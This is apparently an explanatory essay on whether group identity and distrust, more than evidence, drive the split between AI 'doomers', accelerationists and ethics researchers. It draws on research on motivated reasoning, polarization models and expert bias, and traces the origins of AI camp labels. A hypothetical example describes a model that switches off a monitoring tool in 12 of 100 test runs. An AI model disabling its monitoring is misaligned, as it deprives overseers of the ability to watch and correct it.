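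Group identity is also hard to measure. On the Cultural Cognition Project's site, Kahan says he doubts that many people define themselves by ideological groups. He uses political outlook as a proxy for the smaller groups people really belong to. That is reasonable, but people with the same outlook also tend to read the same news and trust the same experts, so a correlation between outlook and judgment could come from group loyalty, the news or the experts. Camp labels in AI are proxies with the same weakness. Two people called doomers might share friends, or they might only have read the same papers and found them convincing.

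### Is selective checking motivated reasoning?

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also object that motivated numeracy, as Kahan explains it, isn't motivated reasoning by his own definition. On his account, numerate people in the gun-control experiment check the table when their first impression is unwelcome and stop at that impression when it suits them. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue that people who feel threatened by the table do the arithmetic properly and get the right answer. Their motive leads them to reason, but they don't adjust the weight of the evidence to protect their group.

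The absence of a threat to identity can't explain why numerate people stopped calculating when the gun-control table seemed to favour their side, because they often worked out the proportions in the skin-cream version, where nothing threatened their identity either. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that people may avoid checking a political result because they fear what they will find. That fear would also be a motive, but a motive to avoid reasoning, as when people choose not to read a newspaper that opposes their views. The two conclude that the motivated numeracy finding wouldn't support Kahan's thesis even if it replicated, because correct calculation could produce the same pattern.

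Glüer-Pagin and Spectre's argument works against Kahan's narrow definition. It is less persuasive if motivated reasoning means any reasoning steered by a goal other than accuracy, because deciding when to stop checking is part of reasoning. Suppose Ruth looks for bugs in every reassuring safety test and never in an alarming one. The bugs she finds are real, and she corrects them honestly. But the errors in the alarming tests remain, so over the years her view of the evidence becomes too pessimistic. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre acknowledge that something may still be irrational here, and they point to philosophers who think a belief can be unjustified when a person has neglected easily available evidence.

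Selective checking doesn't by itself show loyalty either. A surprising result is more likely to contain a mistake than an expected one, so a researcher with limited time has good reason to check the surprising result first. Ruth expects alarming results, so she would check reassuring ones more often even if nobody else learned her conclusions.

### How distrust alone can produce camps

Distrust can also divide a whole community. In *Scientific Polarization*, the philosophers O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) use computer simulations to work out how. They begin with a medical dispute about Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Some physicians believe that the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and that patients need much longer treatment. Most physicians think the lingering symptoms come from earlier damage or other illnesses, and that long courses of antibiotics don't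 help. Both sides seem to want to relieve suffering, and they can read the same studies. But one side regards the other as quacks, and the other suspects it of serving industry interests, so each discounts the other's evidence.

In the simulation, a group of scientists chooses between two treatments. They all know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works more often, but they know only that it is either somewhat better or somewhat worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. Those above 0.5 try B on some patients and share the results with everyone. The others use A and learn nothing new from it. If all the scientists trust one another's results, they always end up agreeing, usually on the better treatment.

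O'Connor and Weatherall then make each scientist less certain of a colleague's results the more the two of them disagree. If *d* is the distance between their beliefs, *m* is how fast distrust grows with distance, and *p* is how probable the scientist thought the result was before hearing of it, then

confidence that the result is real = 1 − *d* × *m* × (1 − *p*).

When two scientists agree exactly, *d* is 0 and the confidence is 1, so each accepts the other's results completely. When *d* × *m* reaches 1, the confidence is *p* and the scientist learns nothing from the report. With *m* at 2, this happens once two scientists are 0.5 apart. In between, the scientist uses Jeffrey's rule, which takes a weighted average of what he would believe if the result were real and what he would believe if it weren't.

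For example, one scientist starts with a belief of 0.6 in B and another with 0.3. The first tries B on ten patients and seven recover, so her belief rises to 0.88. The second hears about her result, but his belief rises only to 0.45. If he had trusted her fully, it would have risen to 0.68 and he would have started trying B himself. Instead he keeps using A and gathers no evidence of his own about B. Both beliefs have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so he will discount her next result more heavily.

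Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the simulations ended in a permanent split, 40 percent in agreement on the better treatment and 10 percent in agreement on the worse one. They warn against taking these shares too seriously, because the shares depend on the settings. The direction of the effect is more informative, with stronger distrust producing more splits and leaving more scientists with the false belief. Even when distrust was too weak to cause a permanent split, agreement typically took two to three times as long. In another version, scientists distrusted distant colleagues so much that they took those colleagues' results as evidence for the opposite, like a reader whose likelihood ratio falls below 1. Splits were slightly more common in that version.

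Members of a camp tend to agree about many things, so a split over one treatment isn't yet a camp. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2020) therefore gave the simulated scientists two unrelated questions and made their trust in each other depend on how close their beliefs were on both. In the simplest version, half the group is certain of one answer to the first question, and the other half is just as certain of the opposite. The group then tends to split the same way on the second question. Which side gets the second question right varies by chance from one simulation to the next. Weatherall and O'Connor note that the fixed first belief could equally represent a social identity, such as membership of a political party.

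In the simulation, people can form camps with matching opinions on unrelated subjects even though none of them has any standing to protect. They all want the truth and follow a rule most scientists would defend, to be wary of people who seem to have been wrong before. If researchers found that doomers and accelerationists disagreed about everything from deceptive models to chip exports, that alone wouldn't be evidence of identity-protective cognition. Nor would it mean that each camp's opinions follow from a deeper philosophy.

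Camps may form even without distrust. *Rational Factionalization for Agents with Probabilistically Related Beliefs* (Freeborn, 2024) presents a model in which ideally rational people divide into factions because their beliefs about one question affect their beliefs about others. In AI, for example, a researcher who thinks models behave in tests as they do in ordinary use will learn a lot from an alarming test result, while one who thinks the model responds to tests as if they were fiction will learn very little. The two can trust the laboratory equally and still disagree about the model, and about other questions that depend on the same background belief.

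Weatherall and O'Connor say that their models show what could happen, and they list important simplifications. Everyone in the simulations shares honest, unbiased data, so distrust can only do harm, whereas in real life it can protect people from misleading sources. Under a different rule for trust, in which people judged a colleague by the question on which they agreed most, adding questions could bring them closer together. That rule might be as realistic as the one in the simulations for AI researchers, who agree about a great deal of mathematics and engineering.

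The simulations also assume a tendency to distrust without explaining where it comes from, and loyalty might be the source. Daniel's distrust of the laboratory is a separate explanation if it comes from the laboratory's past errors, but not if he distrusts it because his friends make fun of it, since group loyalty is then causing the distrust. His likelihood ratio of 1.2 doesn't distinguish between these cases.

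### Paying people to be right

Paying people for correct answers is one way to find out whether they believe what they say. People who know the right answer but give a different one out of loyalty to their group should switch to the right one when paid. The payment should not have this effect on those who sincerely believe the wrong answer, because they don't know a better one, although it may persuade them to think harder. The experiments so far have tested the American public, with mixed results.

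In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues asked factual questions that Democrats and Republicans usually answer differently. Small payments for correct answers reduced the partisan gap by more than half. When participants could also earn money for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by about four-fifths. Many participants apparently had no firm belief and had answered to support their party, which is expressive responding or something close to it.

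Peterson and Iyengar (2021) found far fewer insincere answers in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*. They let participants look up information before answering, as people can in ordinary life. Paying for correct answers narrowed the partisan gap only modestly and didn't change which sources people consulted, so they concluded that most of the disagreement was sincere. The two studies may be compatible, because people may give the answer that favors their party when they have no idea, but believe what they say after reading a source they trust.

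The most useful study for interpreting the table experiments is Khanna and Sood's *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning* (2018), which extended Kahan's gun-control task. They offered some participants a small payment for accurately reporting what the data showed, and part of the partisan gap disappeared. Some people had evidently understood an unwelcome table but still given the answer they preferred. But when payment made participants more willing to report unwelcome results, they also became more biased in judging the study's credibility. AI researchers could easily respond the same way to an unwelcome test result, reporting it accurately but doubting the test.

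In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) also varied participants' social goals. Across four experiments with 3,364 Americans, paying people to be accurate reduced partisan bias in their judgments of news headlines by about 30 percent. Paying people instead to pick out headlines that their political allies would like made them less accurate. This is fairly direct evidence that wanting to please one's side can make judgments worse, but it is unclear whether those people came to believe the headlines or just answered with their allies' tastes in mind.

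How much a gap shrinks when people are paid is therefore hard to interpret. The reduction could reflect expressive responding, or sincere bias that people overcome once they have a reason to try. Any remaining gap could come from prior beliefs and distrust, or from a loyalty that a dollar or two is too little to overcome. If Kahan's objection to such payments is right, a bias that disappears under payment could still be real in daily life.

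### What each explanation predicts

Loyalty to a group is easier to tell apart from prior beliefs if researchers keep the report the same and vary the author's camp, who will see the reader's verdict, or how much the reader earns for being right.

Changing the author's camp is the least informative of these, because trust and identity both predict a difference. It can even be reasonable to give more weight to the same result when it comes from the other side. Suppose Daniel again thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a laboratory is reliable, but this time he expects an unreliable laboratory to play down danger, and so to report the alarming result with probability only 0.1, whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is then

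(0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1) ÷ (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.225 ÷ 0.125 = 1.8.

Daniel learned less from a laboratory that leaned towards alarm, where his ratio was 1.2 with the same low trust. An accelerationist's admission that a model is dangerous should therefore sway people in every camp. If only accelerationists find it easier to accept, loyalty becomes a more plausible explanation, though they may simply trust their own side more.

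Changing the audience is more revealing. Whether Daniel's friends will see his verdict has no bearing on whether the model deceives people or the laboratory is honest, so a reader who relies only on priors and trust should give the same answer in private and in public. But identity-protective cognition is supposed to be a habit, so it might continue when nobody is watching. A difference between public and private answers would be evidence of social pressure, but no difference wouldn't rule out identity. Social pressure can also produce expressive responding, so researchers would also need a private, paid answer to find out what the person believes.

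In the table, "interest" means money or career, and "tilt" means the part of a reader's judgment that isn't justified by the evidence as that reader honestly sees it.

| Explanation | The author belongs to the reader's own camp, not the rival one | The reader's camp will see the answer | The reader earns money for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior beliefs | No change | No change | Little change, except that the reader may check the calculation more carefully |
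| Trust | The reader gives the report more weight, unless it is just what that camp would say anyway | No change | Little change, except that the reader may look into the author's record |
| Interest | No change, unless accepting the report affects the reader's income | Change only if people who control the reader's pay or career will see it | Less tilt if the payment is large compared with what the reader stands to lose |
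| Identity | An unwelcome result becomes easier to accept, because accepting it is less disloyal | More tilt, though some may remain in private | Less tilt if accuracy comes to matter more than standing, with possible new doubts about the study's credibility |

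## Are experts less prone to it than the public?

Experts seem less prone to identity-protective cognition than the public, but only on the kind of problem they were trained for. The best evidence is an experiment in which American judges ignored a politically charged detail that swayed ordinary people. In other studies, the judgments of scientists and economists varied with their employer, their politics or the name attached to a claim. Most of those differences could have causes other than group loyalty, and none of the studies tested AI researchers.

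### Judges ruling on cases

*“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) argues that earlier research on whether judges are political had two weaknesses. Some researchers correlated judges' rulings with their politics, which can't separate bias from honest disagreement about what the law requires. Others ran experiments on students or the public and assumed that judges would respond the same way. Kahan and colleagues instead gave two invented cases to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, and told them all to rule as a judge would.

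The first case concerned a law against leaving "junk" or "debris" in a national wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 large, refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers providing water for people entering the country illegally. The rest read that they were construction workers who meant to drink the water while building a fence to stop illegal crossings. Whether a refillable container is debris doesn't depend on who left it there, so participants' values shouldn't have affected their answers.

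In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre to warn it that a job applicant secretly belonged to the other side of the abortion debate. Participants had to decide whether he was guilty even if he didn't know that the law forbade the leak. In one version the centre provided information about abortion, and in the other it counselled women on alternatives.

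Among the public, 77 percent of hierarchical individualists ruled against the aid workers, but only 41 percent ruled against the construction workers. Egalitarian communitarians leaned the other way, at 52 and 74 percent. The first group was therefore 36 points more likely to find a violation when the verdict suited its values, and the second group 22 points, for an average of 29. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the same quantity for every group across both cases:

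| Group | Extra chance of finding a violation when the verdict suited the participant's values | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 points | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 points | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 points | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 points | ±12 |

Large majorities of the judges and lawyers reached the same verdict whichever version they read. The 27-point difference between judges and the public is far too large to be due to chance. But given the margin of error, judges could still have a bias of up to about 7 points. Kahan and colleagues calculated that their result was 20 times as probable if judges had no bias as if they had a 10-point bias, but only about three times as probable as if they had a 5-point bias. The students' result is compatible with no bias or with as much as the public's.

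The police case was also a weak test for the lawyers. Between 82 and 95 percent of them found a violation, whatever their values and whichever centre was involved, so their values had little room to make a difference. They were more divided in the case about the water containers.

The same judges and lawyers split over climate change and marijuana legalisation much as the public did, so they weren't unusually apolitical. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training protects people only when they are reasoning about law. They attribute this to professional judgment, a trained habit of noticing what matters in a familiar kind of problem. A strong chess player sees at once which positions are promising, and a good doctor thinks of the likely diseases before ordering tests. Similarly, a lawyer who reads about the water containers attends to the wording of the law and hardly considers who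 the defendants are. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called this "situation sense". Kahan and colleagues also draw on Howard Margolis, who studied how experts judge risk and thought that they sharpen this perception by reviewing their successes and failures.

The explanation fits the results, but loyalty to the profession might instead have counteracted loyalty to a political side, because a judge's standing among other judges depends partly on seeming impartial. The lawyers' results count somewhat against this, since lawyers, who argue for one side for a living, also resisted. But the lawyers were playing the part of judges, so they too may have been trying to seem impartial.

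The results don't fit easily with Kahan's claim that careful reasoners are more partisan. In earlier research, judges averaged 1.23 on a three-question test of reflective thinking, against about 0.65 for the public, so if the claim were right, they should have been the most biased group in the study. Kahan and colleagues reply that professional judgment differs from general reasoning skill. The judges' results need less explanation if Stagnaro and colleagues are right that numeracy doesn't widen the partisan gap.

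Kahan and colleagues think the same protection probably extends to climate scientists and other risk experts when they work in their own fields. They accept that only a study of those experts could settle the question, but claim that experiments on the public have "no probative value" for it. That claim is a little too strong, because such experiments at least show the tendency that training would have to overcome.

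### Scientists and their employers

Risk experts' judgments vary with factors that have little to do with the evidence. Kraus, Malmfors and the psychologist Paul Slovic surveyed members of the US Society of Toxicology and found that those who worked for industry considered chemicals more benign than did those in universities and government. Slovic and his colleagues repeated the survey in Canada and reported in *Intuitive Toxicology II* (1995) that toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their employer, gender and worldview.

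The difference between employers may reflect self-interest, since a chemical company benefits if its scientists find its products safe. It could equally come from who applies for the jobs, because a toxicologist who thinks most chemicals are dangerous is less likely to apply to a company that makes them. Industry toxicologists may also have tested a different range of substances and formed different prior beliefs. The link with worldview is closer to what identity-protective cognition predicts, but it isn't conclusive evidence, because a worldview can also influence which job a scientist takes and whose research she trusts. Researchers could separate some of these causes by surveying the same scientists before and after they changed jobs.

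Training still seems to have made some difference. Members of the public in the Canadian survey doubted that animal studies could predict risks to people, but they had great confidence in those that found a chemical caused cancer. Many of the toxicologists doubted even those studies. The toxicologists apparently relaxed their standards for an alarming result less than the public did.

Scientists' views on nuclear waste differed by field as well as by employer. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Different knowledge could explain this rather than bias, since biologists learn what radiation does to living tissue and engineers learn how to contain it. Life scientists were also more opposed to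 imposing risks on people who hadn't agreed to them, which is a moral position, not a misreading of data.

Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that, even after allowing for field of research, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, in federal organisations or in private research laboratories. Profit can't be the whole explanation, because federal scientists don't earn more if nuclear power expands. They may have wanted to defend their employer's policy, or joined because they already agreed with it. The differences are statistically significant, but modest differences can be significant in a sample of a thousand people, so significance alone doesn't show that employers matter much.

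### Changing the author or the conclusion

An experiment can rule out selection into jobs by randomly assigning what each expert reads. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. Without telling the participants, they varied the name attached to each statement. Some participants saw a mainstream economist's name, others saw the name of someone with a different ideology and less standing in the mainstream, and the rest saw no name.

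Economists agreed less with the same statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream source, but they didn't think of themselves as reasoning this way. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The economic mainstream is biased* (2019), Javdani and Chang report that 82 percent of participants thought people should judge a statement only by its content.

As with party cues, though, participants may reasonably have treated the author's name as evidence about the claim. Javdani and Chang considered and rejected this explanation. Specialists in a topic responded to the names about as much as other economists, who presumably needed the clue more. Changing the names did not affect participants' confidence, but its effect on their agreement varied substantially with their political orientation.

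These results make it less likely that simple deference to expertise is the full explanation, but they don't separate group loyalty from other causes. Specialists may know more about the authors' records and so have better reason to trust some of them. Economists on the left and right may also sincerely disagree about who is reliable. Javdani and Chang describe the bias as following ideology or authority, and a person can defer to a famous name without belonging to any camp.

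Other experiments have varied a study's conclusion rather than its author. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes a classic study in which Abramowitz and colleagues sent each psychologist one of two versions of a manuscript. The versions differed only in whether student activists who had occupied a campus building had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had higher well-being. In a later experiment by Finseraas and colleagues, Norwegian researchers reviewed an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups and rated its design more highly when its conclusion had left-liberal implications.

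No reviewer's job or income depended on these conclusions, but prior beliefs might have influenced their judgments. A surprising result can be a reason to suspect a hidden flaw, as with Daniel and the laboratory. This is a weaker defence of the Norwegian researchers, because they were rating the design, which was the same in both versions.

### When researchers choose the method

Researchers' preferences have more ways to influence a result than reviewers' do, because researchers also decide how to analyse the data. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke had earlier asked 158 researchers, in 71 teams, to test, using the same data, whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the teams began, they also asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

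Borjas and Breznau reanalysed these estimates and found that teams in favour of immigration tended to report more positive effects on support for social programmes than teams opposed to it. Among the opposed teams, 11.9 percent of estimates were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8 percent among the favourable teams. After adjusting for differences such as academic discipline, Borjas and Breznau estimated that going from an opposed team to a favourable one was like moving from the 16th percentile of all estimates to the 63rd.

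About two-thirds of that difference came from combinations of five decisions about method. For example, a team could measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by the number of people arriving each year, and it could include or leave out the 2016 survey. A reasonable researcher might choose either option. But other participants, who scored descriptions of the methods without seeing the results, gave teams with strong views on either side lower average scores than moderate teams.

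Borjas and Breznau suggest that a researcher who finds an appealing result may stop looking for alternatives, much as Ruth would if she looked for bugs only in tests with reassuring results. If they are right, researchers can bias their findings without misreading their data. The two don't know whether the teams did this consciously, or which analyses the teams tried and discarded.

Self-interest is an unlikely explanation, because the teams' work wasn't meant to lead to separate publications. Prior beliefs don't seem to explain the pattern either, since it remained when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for how strongly each team had expected the hypothesis to be true. That points towards motivated reasoning, but not specifically towards identity, because a researcher can want looser immigration laws for her own reasons, whatever her friends think.

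The pattern is doubtful, however. Only 9 of the 71 teams opposed immigration, and the two sides' average estimates were close together until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for discipline. The original organisers had concluded that researchers' characteristics didn't explain the variation. Borjas and Breznau object that the earlier analysis held the choice of method constant, which would hide any influence politics had through that choice. This is a good objection, but it doesn't prove that politics had such an influence.

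The sharpest criticism comes from Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), who say in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau rejected the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) and stood by their conclusion. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, goes further and argues that the data could be read as showing no detectable bias.

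Borjas and Breznau had tried to anticipate such doubts by running 883 versions of their own analysis, and 88 percent of them showed an effect at a lenient threshold (p < 0.10). But that agreement would add little support if all the versions used the same faulty coding. Until independent researchers settle the dispute, the study better illustrates how politics could enter an analysis than how often it does.

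### Which of these cases does AI risk resemble?

Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that values influence the views of risk held by the public and also by scientists, "particularly when they are working at the limits of their expertise". The judges were working well within their expertise. They had a settled method for interpreting statutes and frequent practice on similar problems, and higher courts can overturn a bad ruling. They had also learned in training which facts to ignore. The immigration teams were skilled too, but they had no agreed method and no way to find out which estimate was right.

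Ruth and Daniel's disagreement involves questions of both kinds. Whether the model switched off the monitoring tool in 12 of 100 runs is a narrow technical question. Anyone with access can read the logs and run the test again, and people who do this every week soon learn what a faulty test looks like. On questions like this, AI researchers may have the kind of protection that judges have in court, though it may be weaker because statutory interpretation changes slowly, while a test that worked on last year's model may not work on the next one.

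Ruth and Daniel would find it harder to settle whether the scenario was realistic. They could change the instructions and see whether the behaviour disappears, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a realistic instruction. Here they are more like the immigration teams, since each can reach the answer they expected through a series of defensible choices. The laboratory's identity adds another difficulty. A judge has a clear legal reason to ignore who left the water in the desert, but a researcher has some reason to care who ran a test, because some laboratories are more careful than others. Daniel has no rule for deciding how much of his distrust is justified.

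Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is the question least like the judges' cases. Nobody has seen such a catastrophe, there is no settled method for estimating its probability, and a forecaster who is wrong may not find out for decades. The answer also depends on what companies and governments will do, which is outside most researchers' training. Surveys of AI researchers often include this kind of forecast.

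An older study by Redding and Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues discuss, suggests that the same experts can be impartial on a narrow question but divided on a broad one. Judges and law students were shown research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The judges' politics didn't affect whether they would admit the research as evidence, although the students' politics did. But when judges decided whether the research should determine if the death penalty was constitutional, their answers followed their politics and prior opinions, as the students' did. This wasn't necessarily bias, because constitutional questions involve moral judgments on which people can reasonably disagree, as does the question of how much risk from AI is acceptable.

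Experts' impartiality on narrow questions is therefore weak evidence that they will be impartial on broad ones. The judges who ignored politics in the water case still divided over climate change. A researcher who checks alarming and reassuring test results with equal care may be as prone to identity-protective cognition as anyone else when predicting whether AI will end humanity.

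## Where did the AI labels come from, and what do they do?

Effective altruists and effective accelerationists chose their own names. Most of the other labels in the argument over AI, including "doomer", "decel" and "TESCREAL", came from opponents, who usually meant them as insults. According to Kahan's theory, such insults can turn a disagreement about a risk into a test of loyalty. But he and his colleagues tested the idea on the American public, not AI researchers, using a story about a virus. Most accounts of what the AI labels do come from people who took part in the argument or reported on it.

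### Names that people chose for themselves

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its founders, including the philosopher William MacAskill, chose the name in 2011. Many members came to think that AI might wipe out humanity, and some made careers of trying to prevent that.

Benjamin Noys, a critic of accelerationism, says in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that he coined the term more than ten years ago. He defines it as a cultural movement that embraced technology as a way to get beyond capitalism. The movement also had a right wing, which looked to the philosopher Nick Land, and violent far-right extremists now use the word for attacks meant to speed up social conflict. An AI developer who just wants fewer rules therefore shares a label with these extremists.

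Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* traces the label to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when three Twitter users took credit for inventing a new philosophy. One of them, Swarthy, immediately published a newsletter distinguishing e/acc from effective altruism and right-wing accelerationism. The best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as Beff Jezos.

The founders have openly said that the name was partly a joke. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (diyhpl.us, 2023), a rough transcript of a conversation with Marc Andreessen, Verdon said that effective altruism was popular and that he and his friends had decided to "troll them a bit". He thought a friend called Zesty, apparently Swarthy, had come up with the name. Another founder, Bayeslord, said they had put a joke label on beliefs that many people already held. He thought that publishing short principles instead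 of long rebuttals had left critics with less to attack. If he is right, people could join before anyone had explained the movement's views in detail.

Many people did join the e/acc (effective accelerationism) camp, at least in public. Mindplex's *At All Costs* (2024) reports that Andreessen, Garry Tan and the former drug-company executive Martin Shkreli all put e/acc in their Twitter biographies. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* harshly criticizes both "effective accelerationism" and "effective altruism" as self-chosen names that give people an easy way to brand themselves as deep-thinking do-gooders.

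But people who use the same label can want different things. In the 2023 conversation, Andreessen called himself an accelerationist without irony, but he wasn't sure he was a full effective accelerationist. (Some later accounts, including the student newspaper article *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), call him a founder of e/acc.) He wanted more technology and economic growth because he thought stagnation had made politics zero-sum. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Verdon and Bayeslord, July 2022) had already gone much further. It described capitalism as a form of intelligence, proposed following the "will of the universe" towards ever greater civilisations, and said that e/acc had no particular allegiance to biological life.

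### Names that opponents supplied

In that founding text, Verdon and Bayeslord called their opponents "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). By the 2023 conversation, the labels were shorter. Verdon complained of a "decel psyop" by people who wanted to slow technology down in order to control it, and said that talented friends had become "doomerpilled" and depressed about the future. Another speaker said that certain "AI safetyists" tended to favour total surveillance under whoever they considered the wisest person. These are early uses of the labels, but not necessarily the first.

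"Doomer" is older than the argument about AI, and it may not have started as an insult. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to "boomer", as in the dismissive "OK boomer". According to the essay, people with very pessimistic views of AI use the word about themselves much less often than outsiders do, though possibly because people who agree with one another don't need a name for what they believe. "Safetyist" is milder, since people in the field call their work AI safety.

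People have since used "decel" for matters unrelated to AI risk. A headline in the technology publication 404 Media, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, applied the insult to the accelerationists' own candidate. The article also mocked effective accelerationists for having "methodically" shot off their own toes.

TESCREAL comes from a different set of opponents, the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who coined it in 2023, as Mathur recounts. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which are overlapping movements with large hopes for technology and the far future. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, says it is just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview. Torres applies it both to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence,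 and to Demis Hassabis, who runs one of the laboratories competing in that race.

Torres also calls the ultimate aims of AI safety, as its founders conceived it, broadly "pro-extinctionist", even though those founders set out to prevent extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. In Torres's reading, he meant anything that would prevent a future utopia of digital posthumans, so never building the technology would itself be a catastrophe. An "aligned" AI would then be one that brings about this utopia, in which our species might have no place. The argument may be fair to some of the founders' writings, but we can learn little from it about an engineer who joined a safety team last year because she doesn't want a chatbot to help somebody make a weapon.

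Accelerationists get similar treatment. Gebru called the first of them "absolutely bonkers", according to *Tech Strikes Back* (RealClearBooks, 2024). The blog Xenogothic takes the older accelerationism seriously, but its post *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses the new kind as "rubbish" and rebranded market optimism. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) argues that the movement subordinates human dignity to a technological future that it presents as inevitable. Techdirt has also published *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, an attack on alarmists, so one publication can use labels against both sides.

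In a forum discussion, *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, one contributor says that effective accelerationists worship entropy in practice, but admits that they would deny it. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* objects to "smears" that effective accelerationists would accept an AI that kills everyone, and points out that Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness in it would be worth less. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of wanting everything dead, but it doesn't show that Verdon cares whether the surviving minds are human.

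A reader's comment below Verdon and Bayeslord's text is just as mocking but more useful. The reader imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil, to show that a natural tendency isn't good merely because it is natural. Verdon could try to answer that argument, whereas he can do little about being called an entropy worshipper except deny it.

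### What a label can hide

Many people who worked on AI policy criticised the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Thorburn et al., 2023) describes two stereotypes, which it calls "Ethics" and "Alignment", that hardened in that dispute. The Ethics stereotype is of people who care about bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers, regard these as social problems, think the excitement about AI is unjustified and reject effective altruism. The Alignment stereotype is of effective altruists who care about human extinction, regard it as a technical problem and think the excitement is justified.

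Thorburn and colleagues argue that the main real disagreement between Alignment and Ethics researchers is over how likely people are to lose control of AI. Alignment researchers generally expect that somebody will eventually build systems nobody can control, while Ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to many others, such as how urgent the problem is and who should get the funding. But both groups worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously. Some people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype.

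The usual names make the overlap harder to see. Calling one group "AI ethics" suggests that the other doesn't care about ethics, although some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. Calling the other "AI safety" suggests that a biased algorithm isn't a safety problem for the person it harms. "Near-term" makes people sound short-sighted for working on problems that will probably last for decades.

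Some of the distrust came from differences in conversational style rather than from evidence or loyalty. Thorburn and colleagues had heard of Alignment researchers who went to Ethics conferences and bluntly asked people why they dismissed the danger of rogue AI. That may be ordinary conversation among Alignment researchers, but the people they questioned felt interrogated. The paper is an essay based on published commentary and anecdotes like this one, and its authors withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check all of it. It is good evidence that the stereotypes leave things out, but surveys are a better guide to how many researchers fit them.

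"Doomer" hides differences in the same way. *Some reasons to not say doomer* reports that its author took the word to mean somebody who puts the chance of disaster above about 80 percent, then asked people at a party and got several other definitions. *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates people who think extinction is plausible enough to take precautions against from people who think it highly probable. Some heads of AI laboratories belong to the first group, and Yudkowsky belongs to the second. Neither definition specifies what a person wants done about the risk. Two researchers could argue about whether the doomers are right without realizing that they mean different people.

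Labels can also destroy useful evidence. Thorburn and colleagues borrow the term "surprising validators" for people whose word counts for more because their group would be expected to disagree, such as an accelerationist who admits that a model is dangerous. But if giving a warning makes anyone a "doomer", there can be no surprising validators. The accelerationist would count as having changed sides, and his old friends could discount what he said.

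### An experiment with a virus

In a study of Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects, Kahan and colleagues tested how contempt spreads to a new risk. Surveys in the spring of 2016 showed that Americans were not meaningfully split over Zika by ideology or religion. But advocacy groups had already begun to tie it to other political issues, with some blaming global warming for its spread and others blaming illegal immigration.

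YouGov recruited 2,400 American adults, and each read one of three news stories about Zika. All three had the same accurate health information, including official advice about sex and pregnancy, but different headlines and openings. One story was only about public health. Another opened with an environmental group's warning that global warming would help the virus spread, and it listed Zika with climate dangers such as droughts and hurricanes. The third opened with an anti-immigration group's warning that infected immigrants would bring the virus, and it listed Zika with unemployment, crime and taxes.

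Participants then said how risky they thought Zika was and how worried they were that it would reach them. Kahan and colleagues combined the answers into one scale, measured in standard deviations, with zero as roughly average concern. They were mainly interested in egalitarian communitarians, who tend to worry about the climate, and hierarchical individualists, who tend to worry about immigration.

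| Story | Concern among egalitarian communitarians | Concern among hierarchical individualists |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Global warming | 0.25 | −0.49 |
| Illegal immigration | −0.05 | 0.16 |

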